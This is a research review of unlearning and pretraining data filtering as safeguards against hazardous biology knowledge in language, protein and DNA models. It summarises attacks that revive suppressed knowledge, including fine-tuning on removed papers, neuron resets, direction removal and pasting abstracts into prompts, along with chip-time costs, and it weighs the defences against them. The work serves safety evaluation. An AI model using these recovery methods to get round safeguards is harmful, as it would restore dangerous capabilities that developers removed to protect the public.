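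The report describes two ways of hiding an answer. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off activity that scrambles the rest of the calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test work this way, and RMU's objective comes close to specifying such a trigger. Other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. They suppress it by turning up neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, turns them up by a factor of several hundred.

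The researchers intervened in the models, so this is more than a correlation. In several models, they reset a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. In models treated with two other methods, they removed a single direction from the internal signal, which raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

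These explanations are reasonably consistent with each other. A mechanism can block answers without changing the facts stored in the model. It can be small, so adding it doesn't move the weights far, and it can work through a few strong directions in the model's activity. It may also respond to the form of a question, which would explain what Yoon and colleagues saw.

### Methods that resist relearning better

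Researchers who design unlearning methods have known about relearning for several years, and some of the newer methods are much harder to undo. Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025, prepares for an attack by simulating a small one. In place of the ordinary unlearning loss, it minimises the worst value that the loss takes within a short distance ρ of the current weights:

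min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_unlearn(θ + δ) ]

The knowledge should then stay hidden if further training moves the weights by less than ρ in any direction, but an attacker can move them further. Xiao and colleagues trained models on four fifths of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Sharpness-aware training sometimes reduced the recovery slightly, but it often reduced general ability somewhat too.

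Qian and colleagues introduced layered unlearning in 2025. It builds on the idea that unlearning adds blocking mechanisms, and is designed to add several that an attacker has to defeat separately. In the simplest version, the developer splits the forget set into halves A and B. The first stage makes the model unlearn A while keeping B, and the second makes it unlearn both. Training on B then undoes the second stage but should leave the first intact, because the first stage hid A while the model still knew B. Layering made several unlearning methods more resistant to attackers who have part of the forget set. By the same logic, though, an attacker who has A is likely to recover B as well, because relearning A requires defeating both mechanisms.

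Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about distance to design a defence called weight-space regularisation. It adds terms to the training objective that push the unlearned model's weights away from the original's, so that further training can't easily restore what was unlearned. They report that it resists relearning better than any earlier method, in the same setting where training on retained pictures had restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge. They showed this with image classifiers, and nobody knows yet how far a developer can push a large language model's weights without harming its other abilities.

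The strongest published results for language models come from Xiao and colleagues. Before calculating the unlearning loss, their method subtracts the dominant components v₁, v₂, … from the internal activity, along with its average direction v₀:

h′ = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

The loss then depends on what is left, so training has to disturb the minor components that attackers find hard to restore. The team combined this with two methods by other researchers. One makes each layer's output on forget-set text perpendicular to its original output, and the other removes dominant directions from the gradient before each step. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack that uses four fifths of the forget set. Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

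| Forget set | Original model | RMU, before → after attack | Combined method, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

On the academic test MMLU, the combined method scored 64 to 65 per cent, almost the same as the original model's 65.1, while RMU lowered the score by 8 to 20 points. The combined method is a large improvement over the methods that Deeb and Roger attacked, and it also helped on models from Google and Alibaba.

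This result still covers only one family of attacks. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts and weight compression, which can also revive hidden knowledge, to future work. Their formula implies that an attacker who trains for longer gets further, although they argue that gradients along the minor components tend to cancel out across a batch, so even long training could not reliably restore those components. They also did not compare the result with a model retrained without the forget set. Multiple-choice scores near 25 per cent misled people about the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, so someone should repeat the probability ranking and the neuron analysis on Xiao and colleagues' models.

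Other defences bring smaller gains. Yoon and colleagues rephrase each forget-set question in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't just learn to block one sentence pattern. They found that this made unlearning faster and suppressed the recovery of forgotten knowledge when the model was later trained on harmless text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that withstood training on the forget set itself better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining from scratch. Distilling an unlearned model into a new one, as Lee and colleagues did, protects against recovery better than most of these methods but takes far more compute.

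### Hidden, impossible to remove, or impossible to certify

The evidence that current methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it is strong. It comes from separate groups, which used further training, altered prompts and direct changes to neurons, and it covers both knowledge from pretraining and invented facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, across the models it tested, the methods that looked best before a relearning attack let the most knowledge return after it. RMU had reduced one model's accuracy to near chance, and the attack raised it by 28 percentage points. A developer who picks the method with the lowest score on the forget set may therefore be picking one of the least durable.

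The same study shows that a small gap between the scores before and after an attack can also mislead. Some methods had barely changed the model, so the attack had almost nothing to recover. Unlearning should therefore be judged by how much the model knows after the attack. Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a frontier developer could have better unpublished methods, so the results don't show that unlearning always hides knowledge rather than removing it.

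Knowledge can be removed from a trained model. Xu and colleagues destroyed it beyond recovery by raising the learning rate. It is harder to remove only the chosen knowledge, but Xiao's results suggest that researchers are getting better at this, and no one has proved that doing so must take a lot of compute.

However, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can often infer an apparently erased fact from related facts that it still has. If a model has learned that a woman is Ana's mother and that Ana and Luis are full siblings, it can still infer that she is Luis's mother after that statement is deleted. This problem has little to do with the unlearning algorithm, since a model retrained without the statement could make the same inference. To remove the fact, the developer would have to add the related facts to the forget set as well.

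The remaining claim is that no test can certify removal. This is true of tests that work by attack, because a failed attack may have been too weak. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark tests against attackers who have the weights, know which unlearning method the developer used and adapt to it. Xiao and colleagues define ideal unlearning as leaving almost no mutual information between the weights and the forget set, meaning that someone with the weights could learn almost nothing from them about what the forget set contained. Nobody knows how to measure this mutual information in a model with billions of weights.

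Where a test can't assure a developer that the influence of unwanted documents is gone, retraining the model without those documents or anything derived from them can. The developer doesn't need to attack the retrained model to confirm this, but the assurance is only as good as the developer's records of what went into the training data.

Attack-based tests are still useful for measuring how much effort it takes to recover unlearned knowledge. A test can show that a model did not regain the knowledge after a given number of training steps on a given amount of text. That may be enough for the developer of a closed model that users can't fine-tune. It is less useful to the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train for longer.

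## How long the effect of leaving data out lasts

If a developer leaves certain papers out of the training data and the filter misses none of them, the model contains nothing from those papers for an attacker to recover. But an attacker who has the weights can still train the model on the missing papers. The safeguard's strength then depends on how much training this takes, which researchers call its tamper resistance. They can measure unlearning the same way and compare the two. Filtering usually takes more training to undo, but estimates of its advantage range from one and a half times to more than ten times.

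### Teaching a filtered model the missing biology

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by training them on the hazardous-biology papers that had supplied their keyword list. The attack is strong because the collection includes the papers that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. The team trained each model on the whole collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps.

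The filtered models improved on WMDP-Bio but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end of training. A model protected by circuit breaking caught up with the unfiltered one after a small part of the same training. UK AISI, the government institute that took part in the research, concluded in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that filtering can be "over 10x more effective" at resisting such attacks than defences added after training. Given the Wikipedia experiment, it also seems unlikely that a company fine-tuning a filtered model on unrelated text would restore the missing biology by mistake.

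The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, which the attack failed to close, was fairly small to begin with. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent, so the team dropped the 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models 34 to 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the team checked which full answer it gave the highest probability. The unfiltered model scored 36 per cent on this version and the filtered models 24 to 27 per cent.

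The unfiltered model scored poorly because the team trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65 per cent on the same reduced set of multiple-choice questions. With a stronger model, filtering would therefore have to keep out more knowledge, and an attacker would have to put more back. Nobody has published the same attack on a filtered model close in ability to the best current models.

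O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make their models harder to teach by training them on the rewritten documents mentioned earlier, in which Claude had replaced correct biology facts with wrong ones. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. On other tests they tended to raise the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned the field's vocabulary even from false papers and could then guess better.

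### Whether the filtered model fully recovered

Published accounts of this experiment disagree. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results, Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning recovered the lost performance in the same experiment, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

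In the original results, the filtered models' scores rose, so the models learned some of the missing knowledge, but they never caught up with the unfiltered model. These results support neither account. In their companion article, O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness, because they don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

Maiwald and colleagues based their cost estimate on how long the attack by O'Brien's team took. Four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and from this Maiwald's team estimated that a single full run would take nearly ten chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. That is a fair estimate for the attack O'Brien's team carried out, but the attack closed only part of the gap, so nobody knows what a complete reversal would cost.

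The correction makes little practical difference, because ten times as much training would still cost only about $500. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 chip-hours, more than a thousand times as much as the attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for very little extra money. They expected the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data.

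### Putting the missing text in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. In the test described earlier, the filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one when they were given the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write the 1,000 questions for that test and asked it to make them hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it.

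Circuit breaking did much better here, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. A circuit-broken model often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and models with both resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. But no defence withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the circuit breaking away and then supplied the abstract.

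The test measures little more than reading comprehension, since each abstract contained the answer. Someone planning laboratory work would have to combine many papers and notice when one was wrong, and a model that wasn't trained on the field might not look for the right things. The result shows that a filtered model can use a relevant passage, but not that access to a library makes it as useful as a model trained on the library's contents.

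### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested whether the effect of a more precise filter would last longer. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them. One version of their method, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text the model reads, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads it.

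Removal had a much larger effect. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free-form answers to health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's, and one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

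The figure of 7,000 reflects how little medicine the model learned from text that contained almost none. A model learns medicine far faster from medical papers, which an attacker would use, so the figure does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute.

Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training an attacker would need to undo each method. They fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and they included a model treated with RMU for comparison. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Before the attack, removal had looked more than 200 times as effective as document filtering, but it took only about 9 times as much training to undo.

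RMU had hurt performance on medical text much more than filtering had, but most of that damage disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The filtered models improved more gradually. One would expect this if the RMU model was recovering knowledge while the filtered models were learning it.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In ordinary filtering, the developer throws the removed documents away. Glarou and Jaggi, in *DETER*, use some of them to train the model away from the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also worked with medicine, and their filter dropped the most medical documents until it had removed 20 per cent of the tokens. They then trained on the remaining text as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents:

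θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical(θ)

Here c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary pretraining continues after each such step, which can repair any damage to the model's other abilities.

The table shows how many tokens of PubMed text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token removal | Filtering with suppression |
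|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the requirement to about 20 times that of filtering alone. The advantage grew with each increase in model size, even though the team used a weaker setting for the largest model to limit the harm to its general abilities. Applying RMU to a model trained on filtered data raised the requirement by less than 50%.

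Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression was harder to undo when they started it later in pretraining and kept the number of steps the same. However, at 521 million parameters, starting early preserved more general and biological knowledge and kept about 85 per cent of the resistance to being undone. They suggest that a small model needs much of its training before medicine becomes distinct enough from other subjects to suppress separately, and that larger models reach this point sooner.

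It is unclear whether suppression leaves a model knowing less about medicine or only makes it slower to learn. The filter lets some medical knowledge through, and the suppression steps may stop the model from building on it. They may instead create a mechanism that suppresses medical text, like the blocking mechanisms found in unlearned models, and someone might find a quick way to bypass it. Glarou and Jaggi tested fine-tuning on medical papers, but nobody has yet examined these models' neurons as Shone and Dunlap did with unlearned models.

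### Protein and DNA models

Developers of specialised biology models have already relied on filtering in public releases. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences as language models learn from sentences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. For the open version of ESM3, a protein model, the developers removed viral sequences and others from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

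The exclusions had the intended effect at first. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the open version of ESM3 became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins. Measuring how long such an effect lasts requires comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and outsiders had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 or ESM3 to use. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained their own.

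The models have the same design as ESM-2, an earlier protein model, and come in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They are trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of it. Some were trained on the whole dataset, and others on versions without any viral proteins or without those from viruses that infect humans. The broadest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8 per cent of the data.

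The team compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered agreement by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for others. This effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, while agreement on other proteins rose equally in both cases.

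The average loss combines very different results for different viruses. Most of the loss came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, the filter barely changed the mutation rankings, because these models learned little about the effects of influenza mutations even with the data.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. At every size, the filtered model came to perform as well as the unfiltered one. The largest needed the most training, 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. It matched the unfiltered model at ranking mutations even sooner than at filling in missing amino acids. Restoring performance on the viruses of greatest concern took no more training than on the rest. The models became slightly worse at non-viral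 proteins, but by far less than they had improved on viral ones.

Harmless data also helped. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. But the same training improved the unfiltered model too, and a clear gap between the two remained. The filtered model had become better at the task in general without learning much about viruses, which is consistent with the Wikipedia result.

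### Attacks on Evo 2

Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, which presents the BioRiskEval tests. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on viral DNA, holding back one species to test it on. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100, the model predicted that species' DNA about as well as the harmless DNA from its original training.

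The model could do this because the fine-tuning data included close relatives. When the team held back a whole genus, the group above species, the model improved much less. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning improved its predictions by about a fifth, while 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. An attacker would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of the virus of interest, though not necessarily on that species.

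Wei and colleagues also tried to read knowledge out of Evo 2 without changing the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a prediction, on a few thousand measured mutations. The probe's rankings scored 0.159 for agreement with the laboratory results, close to the score of a protein model trained on unfiltered viral data. In a post about the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

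That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A probe learns from its own training examples, so some of the 0.159 reflects what the team taught it. The team ran the same test on a Llama model trained on ordinary text rather than DNA sequences, and Evo 2 scored 52.8 per cent higher. The Llama probe must have reached about 0.10, then, which is nearly two thirds of Evo 2's score. Evo 2 contains useful information beyond this, but it may be general knowledge about how genes work, learned from bacteria and animals. Wei, Siegel and Henderson themselves say that agreement of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable malicious use.

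Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had less success restoring the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and measured its perplexity on 12 others. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model is left with at each position, so guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity on the 12 unseen viruses from 3.83 to 3.55, which is still close to guessing. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect only bacteria lowered it to 3.73, and the difference between 3.55 and 3.73 was not statistically significant.

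The team also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. The score is the chance that the model ranks a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and an existing specialist program scored 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues point out that without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the missing ability the attack restored.

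### Why the experiments give such different answers

The results differ widely when the attacks are compared by cost. The costs below use Maiwald and colleagues' prices of $4 for an hour on an H100 and $5 for an hour on an H200. The times for the two medical models are estimates from their size and the number of tokens, at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume.

| Model | What the attack achieved | Chip time | Cost |
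|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter language model, filtered documents | Matched the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text | about 2 seconds | under 1 cent |
| The same, with suppression | Matched the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text | about 40 seconds | about 4 cents |
| Evo 2 | Predicted an unseen species as well as harmless DNA | 0.72 hours | $3 |
| Evo 2 | Came close to an unfiltered protein model at ranking mutations | 28.9 hours | $116 |
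| 3-billion-parameter protein model | Matched its unfiltered twin on viral proteins | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |
| 6.9-billion-parameter language model, filtered documents | Closed part of the gap on WMDP-Bio | about 10 hours | $50 |

Attackers needed the least training to undo filtering in experiments that measured success by how well a model predicts text. The filtered medical model in *DETER* caught up with the unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. Most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary words, numbers and stock phrases, so a model can lower its average loss by picking up the style of such papers without learning much about disease. The attacker's target was also easy to reach because the unfiltered model had no extra training on PubMed.

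Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks support this explanation. Their largest suppressed model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text after about 2 million tokens. After roughly 16 million, it was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A model can therefore reach the target for text while a difference in knowledge remains. This may also partly explain why document filtering beat unlearning by only 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's experiment but by more than 10 times in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which used a test of knowledge. The two teams also compared filtering with different methods, RMU and circuit breaking.

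The protein result is more likely due to the amount of data. The measure of success doesn't explain it, because those models recovered on both kinds of test. Maiwald and colleagues gave their models the sequences that the filter had removed, while the attack by O'Brien and colleagues restored well under one per cent of the missing text. Much of the removed text was harmless, but some of it would have taught the model the background needed to understand the hazardous papers.

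Filters also differ in how much they let through. A database entry for a protein normally names the organism it came from, so Maiwald and colleagues could identify viral sequences almost exactly. Text is harder to sort, and whatever the filter misses leaves an attacker with less to teach the model. Rathi and Radford found a large gap between removing documents and removing tokens, probably partly because documents on other subjects contain medical phrases. But an accurate filter isn't enough to make the effect last, since the protein models still recovered fully.

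The findings on scale also conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens. Differences in training may explain some of this. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more text, so an attack of constant length would shrink as a share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Their larger models learned faster from each step of the attack but also had a wider gap to close.

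Even on a much larger model, such an attack would be inexpensive for a company or a state. At the same efficiency, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 1,500 H100-hours and cost $6,000, while the developer would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the original training. The attack would need many chips at once and more skill than an attack on a small model, and nobody knows whether 300 million tokens would be enough.

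None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Black and colleagues warn that average scores may be a poor guide to it, because people who misuse a model can tolerate far more failures than people developing a medicine. A model that is usually wrong about viruses but occasionally produces a workable design could be more dangerous than one that scores better on average but produces nothing new. Scores can also overstate the danger, since a protein model can regain its benchmark score and still be of no practical use to an attacker.

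### What the attacker still has to find

Filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to obtain from a model, but it doesn't keep that knowledge out permanently. Computing has been a small part of the difficulty in every experiment so far. The rest depends on how easily the attacker can get the data and whether they have the skill to use it.

Most protein and DNA data is free. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences labeled with the name of the virus, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. They do see some hope in controlling data that isn't yet public. Training their models on some families of viruses didn't make them good at others, and Wei and colleagues found the same difficulty between genera. If the relevant sequences were hard to get, an attacker could not easily replace them with sequences from more distantly related viruses.

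Hazardous text takes more effort to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Their estimate for an attacker is an informed guess, and they say that nobody has studied how the quality of such a collection affects the attack. The papers in their own collection came from PubMed, so choosing them was the expensive part. Language models have made that kind of sorting cheaper, as the team's own filter shows. As a precaution, the team kept the documents the filter removed private.

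Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who might misuse a model can't yet fine-tune one. A filtered model gives them less help than an unlearned one does, because jailbreaks and careless fine-tuning can't bring back what it never learned. This protection weakens as coding agents do more of the technical work, and it fails altogether if someone can find a passage with the missing information and paste it into the prompt.

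The low cost of retraining strengthens the earlier argument for leaving doubtful data out now and adding it later if it proves harmless. But with an open-weight model, people other than the developer can add the data too. A vaccine laboratory adding the missing virology data pays the same for computing as an attacker does, and a method such as suppression raises the cost for both. The laboratory would have an advantage only if someone controlled access to the data itself.

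## What leaving data out costs in capability

If a developer leaves virology out of a model's training data, a vaccine laboratory that needs the model to know virology has to teach it. The earlier illustration used an invented value for b, which stands for what a developer gives up by excluding data. Several teams have measured parts of this loss. They found little damage on general tests and clearer damage in subjects close to the filtered one, but their models were far too weak to do research.

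### Building a filter

A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents without using too much compute, so developers often run a fast, crude test before a slower, better one. O'Brien and colleagues started with a keyword list. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and then flag those relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms included the names of dangerous virus families, but also everyday laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme used to copy DNA. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check.

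The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous documents from harmless ones. The team trained theirs on about 198,000 examples. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold. The team set theirs at 0.0105, so even documents with scores barely above zero could be removed. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 per cent for the keyword list alone.

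Two measures describe how well a filter works:

recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

Suppose 10,000 out of a million documents are hazardous, and a filter has 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. It catches 9,800 of the hazardous documents and misses 200. Those 9,800 are 44 per cent of what it removes, so it removes about 22,300 documents, of which about 12,500 are harmless.

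Precision also depends on how common hazardous documents are. If only 1,000 of the million were hazardous and the filter wrongly removed harmless ones at the same rate, it would catch 980 hazardous documents and remove about 12,600 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 7 per cent.

Shilov and colleagues report the 44 and 98 per cent figures as results for the classifier built by O'Brien's team, but in that team's original results they are for the keyword list. The team measured them on a test collection in which 36 per cent of the documents were hazardous. A third of the harmless documents were web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. The 44 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the list performs on ordinary web text.

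O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on their pretraining data, but their labels allow a rough estimate. Llama judged about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged and labelled about 8,500 (11 per cent) hazardous, even though it was told to count borderline cases as hazardous. If that sample was typical, some 30 million of the roughly 34.5 million pretraining documents the list removed were harmless. In the example of a million documents, a filter like this would discard about 74,000 harmless ones, six times as many as the 44 per cent figure implies.

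### The harmless documents a filter removes

Random samples of what the team's two-stage filter removed include a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and a report on lung transplant rejection. They also include a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

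Leaving out the hepatitis study is the worse mistake, because few other documents contain the same findings. A developer can replace the oil story with almost any other news story without losing anything.

A developer can keep more harmless documents by raising the filter's threshold for removal, but the filter then misses more of the documents it is meant to remove. Glarou and Jaggi trained a classifier to rank web documents by their medical content and tested it at two settings.

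| Share of all tokens removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 94% |
| 20% | 99% | 45% |

To catch the second half of the medical documents, the researchers had to remove four times as much text. If harmless and medical documents are about equally long, the harmless text removed rose from 0.3 to 11 per cent of the whole collection. They still chose the 20 per cent setting for their filter, because a model learns quickly from even a few medical documents that slip through.

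### Results on general tests

The next table compares the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues with three filtered ones. All scores are percentages. The two WMDP-Bio columns show the scores given earlier separately for each filter, one for the reduced set of questions and one for the harder version with the answer options hidden. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

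| Filter in main phase, then closing phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keywords, keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier in both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The averages support the team's conclusion that filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities, but the scores are too noisy to rule out a small loss. Nearly all of the rise from 56.0 to 57.9 comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scored 47 per cent and the filtered one 54. Removing virology papers is unlikely to improve that skill by seven points, so the scores must vary by several points for other reasons, and each row describes a single model. Scores on MMLU, which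 includes some biology and medicine, fell slightly in every filtered version.

The evidence on harmless biology is thinner. The team compared the models on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and found little difference. There are only 454 questions, so two equally good models could differ by about six points by chance, or somewhat less if they tend to miss the same questions. A real loss of three or four points would be easy to overlook.

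Chen and colleagues, whose experiment at Anthropic came out in the same month, reported that filtering had reduced harmful knowledge by 33 per cent. They had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so they counted only the part of each score above that:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33 per cent

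The filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly in every hundred. It is reasonable to calculate the reduction as a share of the unfiltered model's score above guessing, since a model with no knowledge would still get some answers right, but this makes a small change sound large. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, the keyword filter used by O'Brien's team reduced the score from 52.8 to 39.9 per cent. That is a drop of 12.9 points, or 46 per cent by the same formula.

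The filtered model showed no significant loss on MMLU, code or prose, while the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. The team chose this filtering threshold from several because it greatly reduced harmful knowledge and did little other damage, so a new training run at the same threshold might look slightly worse. When the team filtered more aggressively, the main losses were in harmless chemistry and biology.

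### Replacing what the filter removes

Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. This separates the effect of removing a particular kind of text from the effect of having less text. But the method requires extra data, so their result applies only to developers with suitable text to spare. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find would have to repeat documents or accept worse ones.

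Developers can also choose replacement documents by subject. When O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier in the closing phase, they filled the gaps with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. That model scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 43.2 per cent for the model filtered by keywords alone. Replacement probably helped, but the filter with the classifier also removed only about half as much of the closing-phase data, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

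Replacing removed data works best for knowledge that many documents share. If a filter drops one paper that explains how immune cells recognise a virus, another paper or a textbook can provide the same explanation. A finding that appeared only in the removed papers cannot be replaced.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Glarou and Jaggi give the clearest figures for how much filtering out one subject damages performance on a closely related one. They removed medicine from the training data, then tested school and college biology with the same 454 questions, but without showing the answer options. The table shows how much the loss on the correct answer rose compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

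| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.44 | 1.01 | 0.59 |

An increase in loss of 0.44 means that the model gave each token of the right answer, on average, about 64 per cent of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. An increase of 1.01 means 36 per cent. On questions outside biology and medicine, none of the three methods raised the loss by more than 0.17. The damage was therefore mostly in the subject closest to what was removed, and an average across all subjects would hardly show it.

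In the largest models, token removal harmed biology performance the most, but it also removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering. It raised the loss on medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering, so the two methods did about the same harm to biology relative to the increase in medical loss. Suppression did less, raising the medical loss by 4.09 and the biology loss by only 0.59.

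To compare the two kinds of filter more directly, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds, removing from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers, as one would expect from a method that keeps the harmless text around a medical passage.

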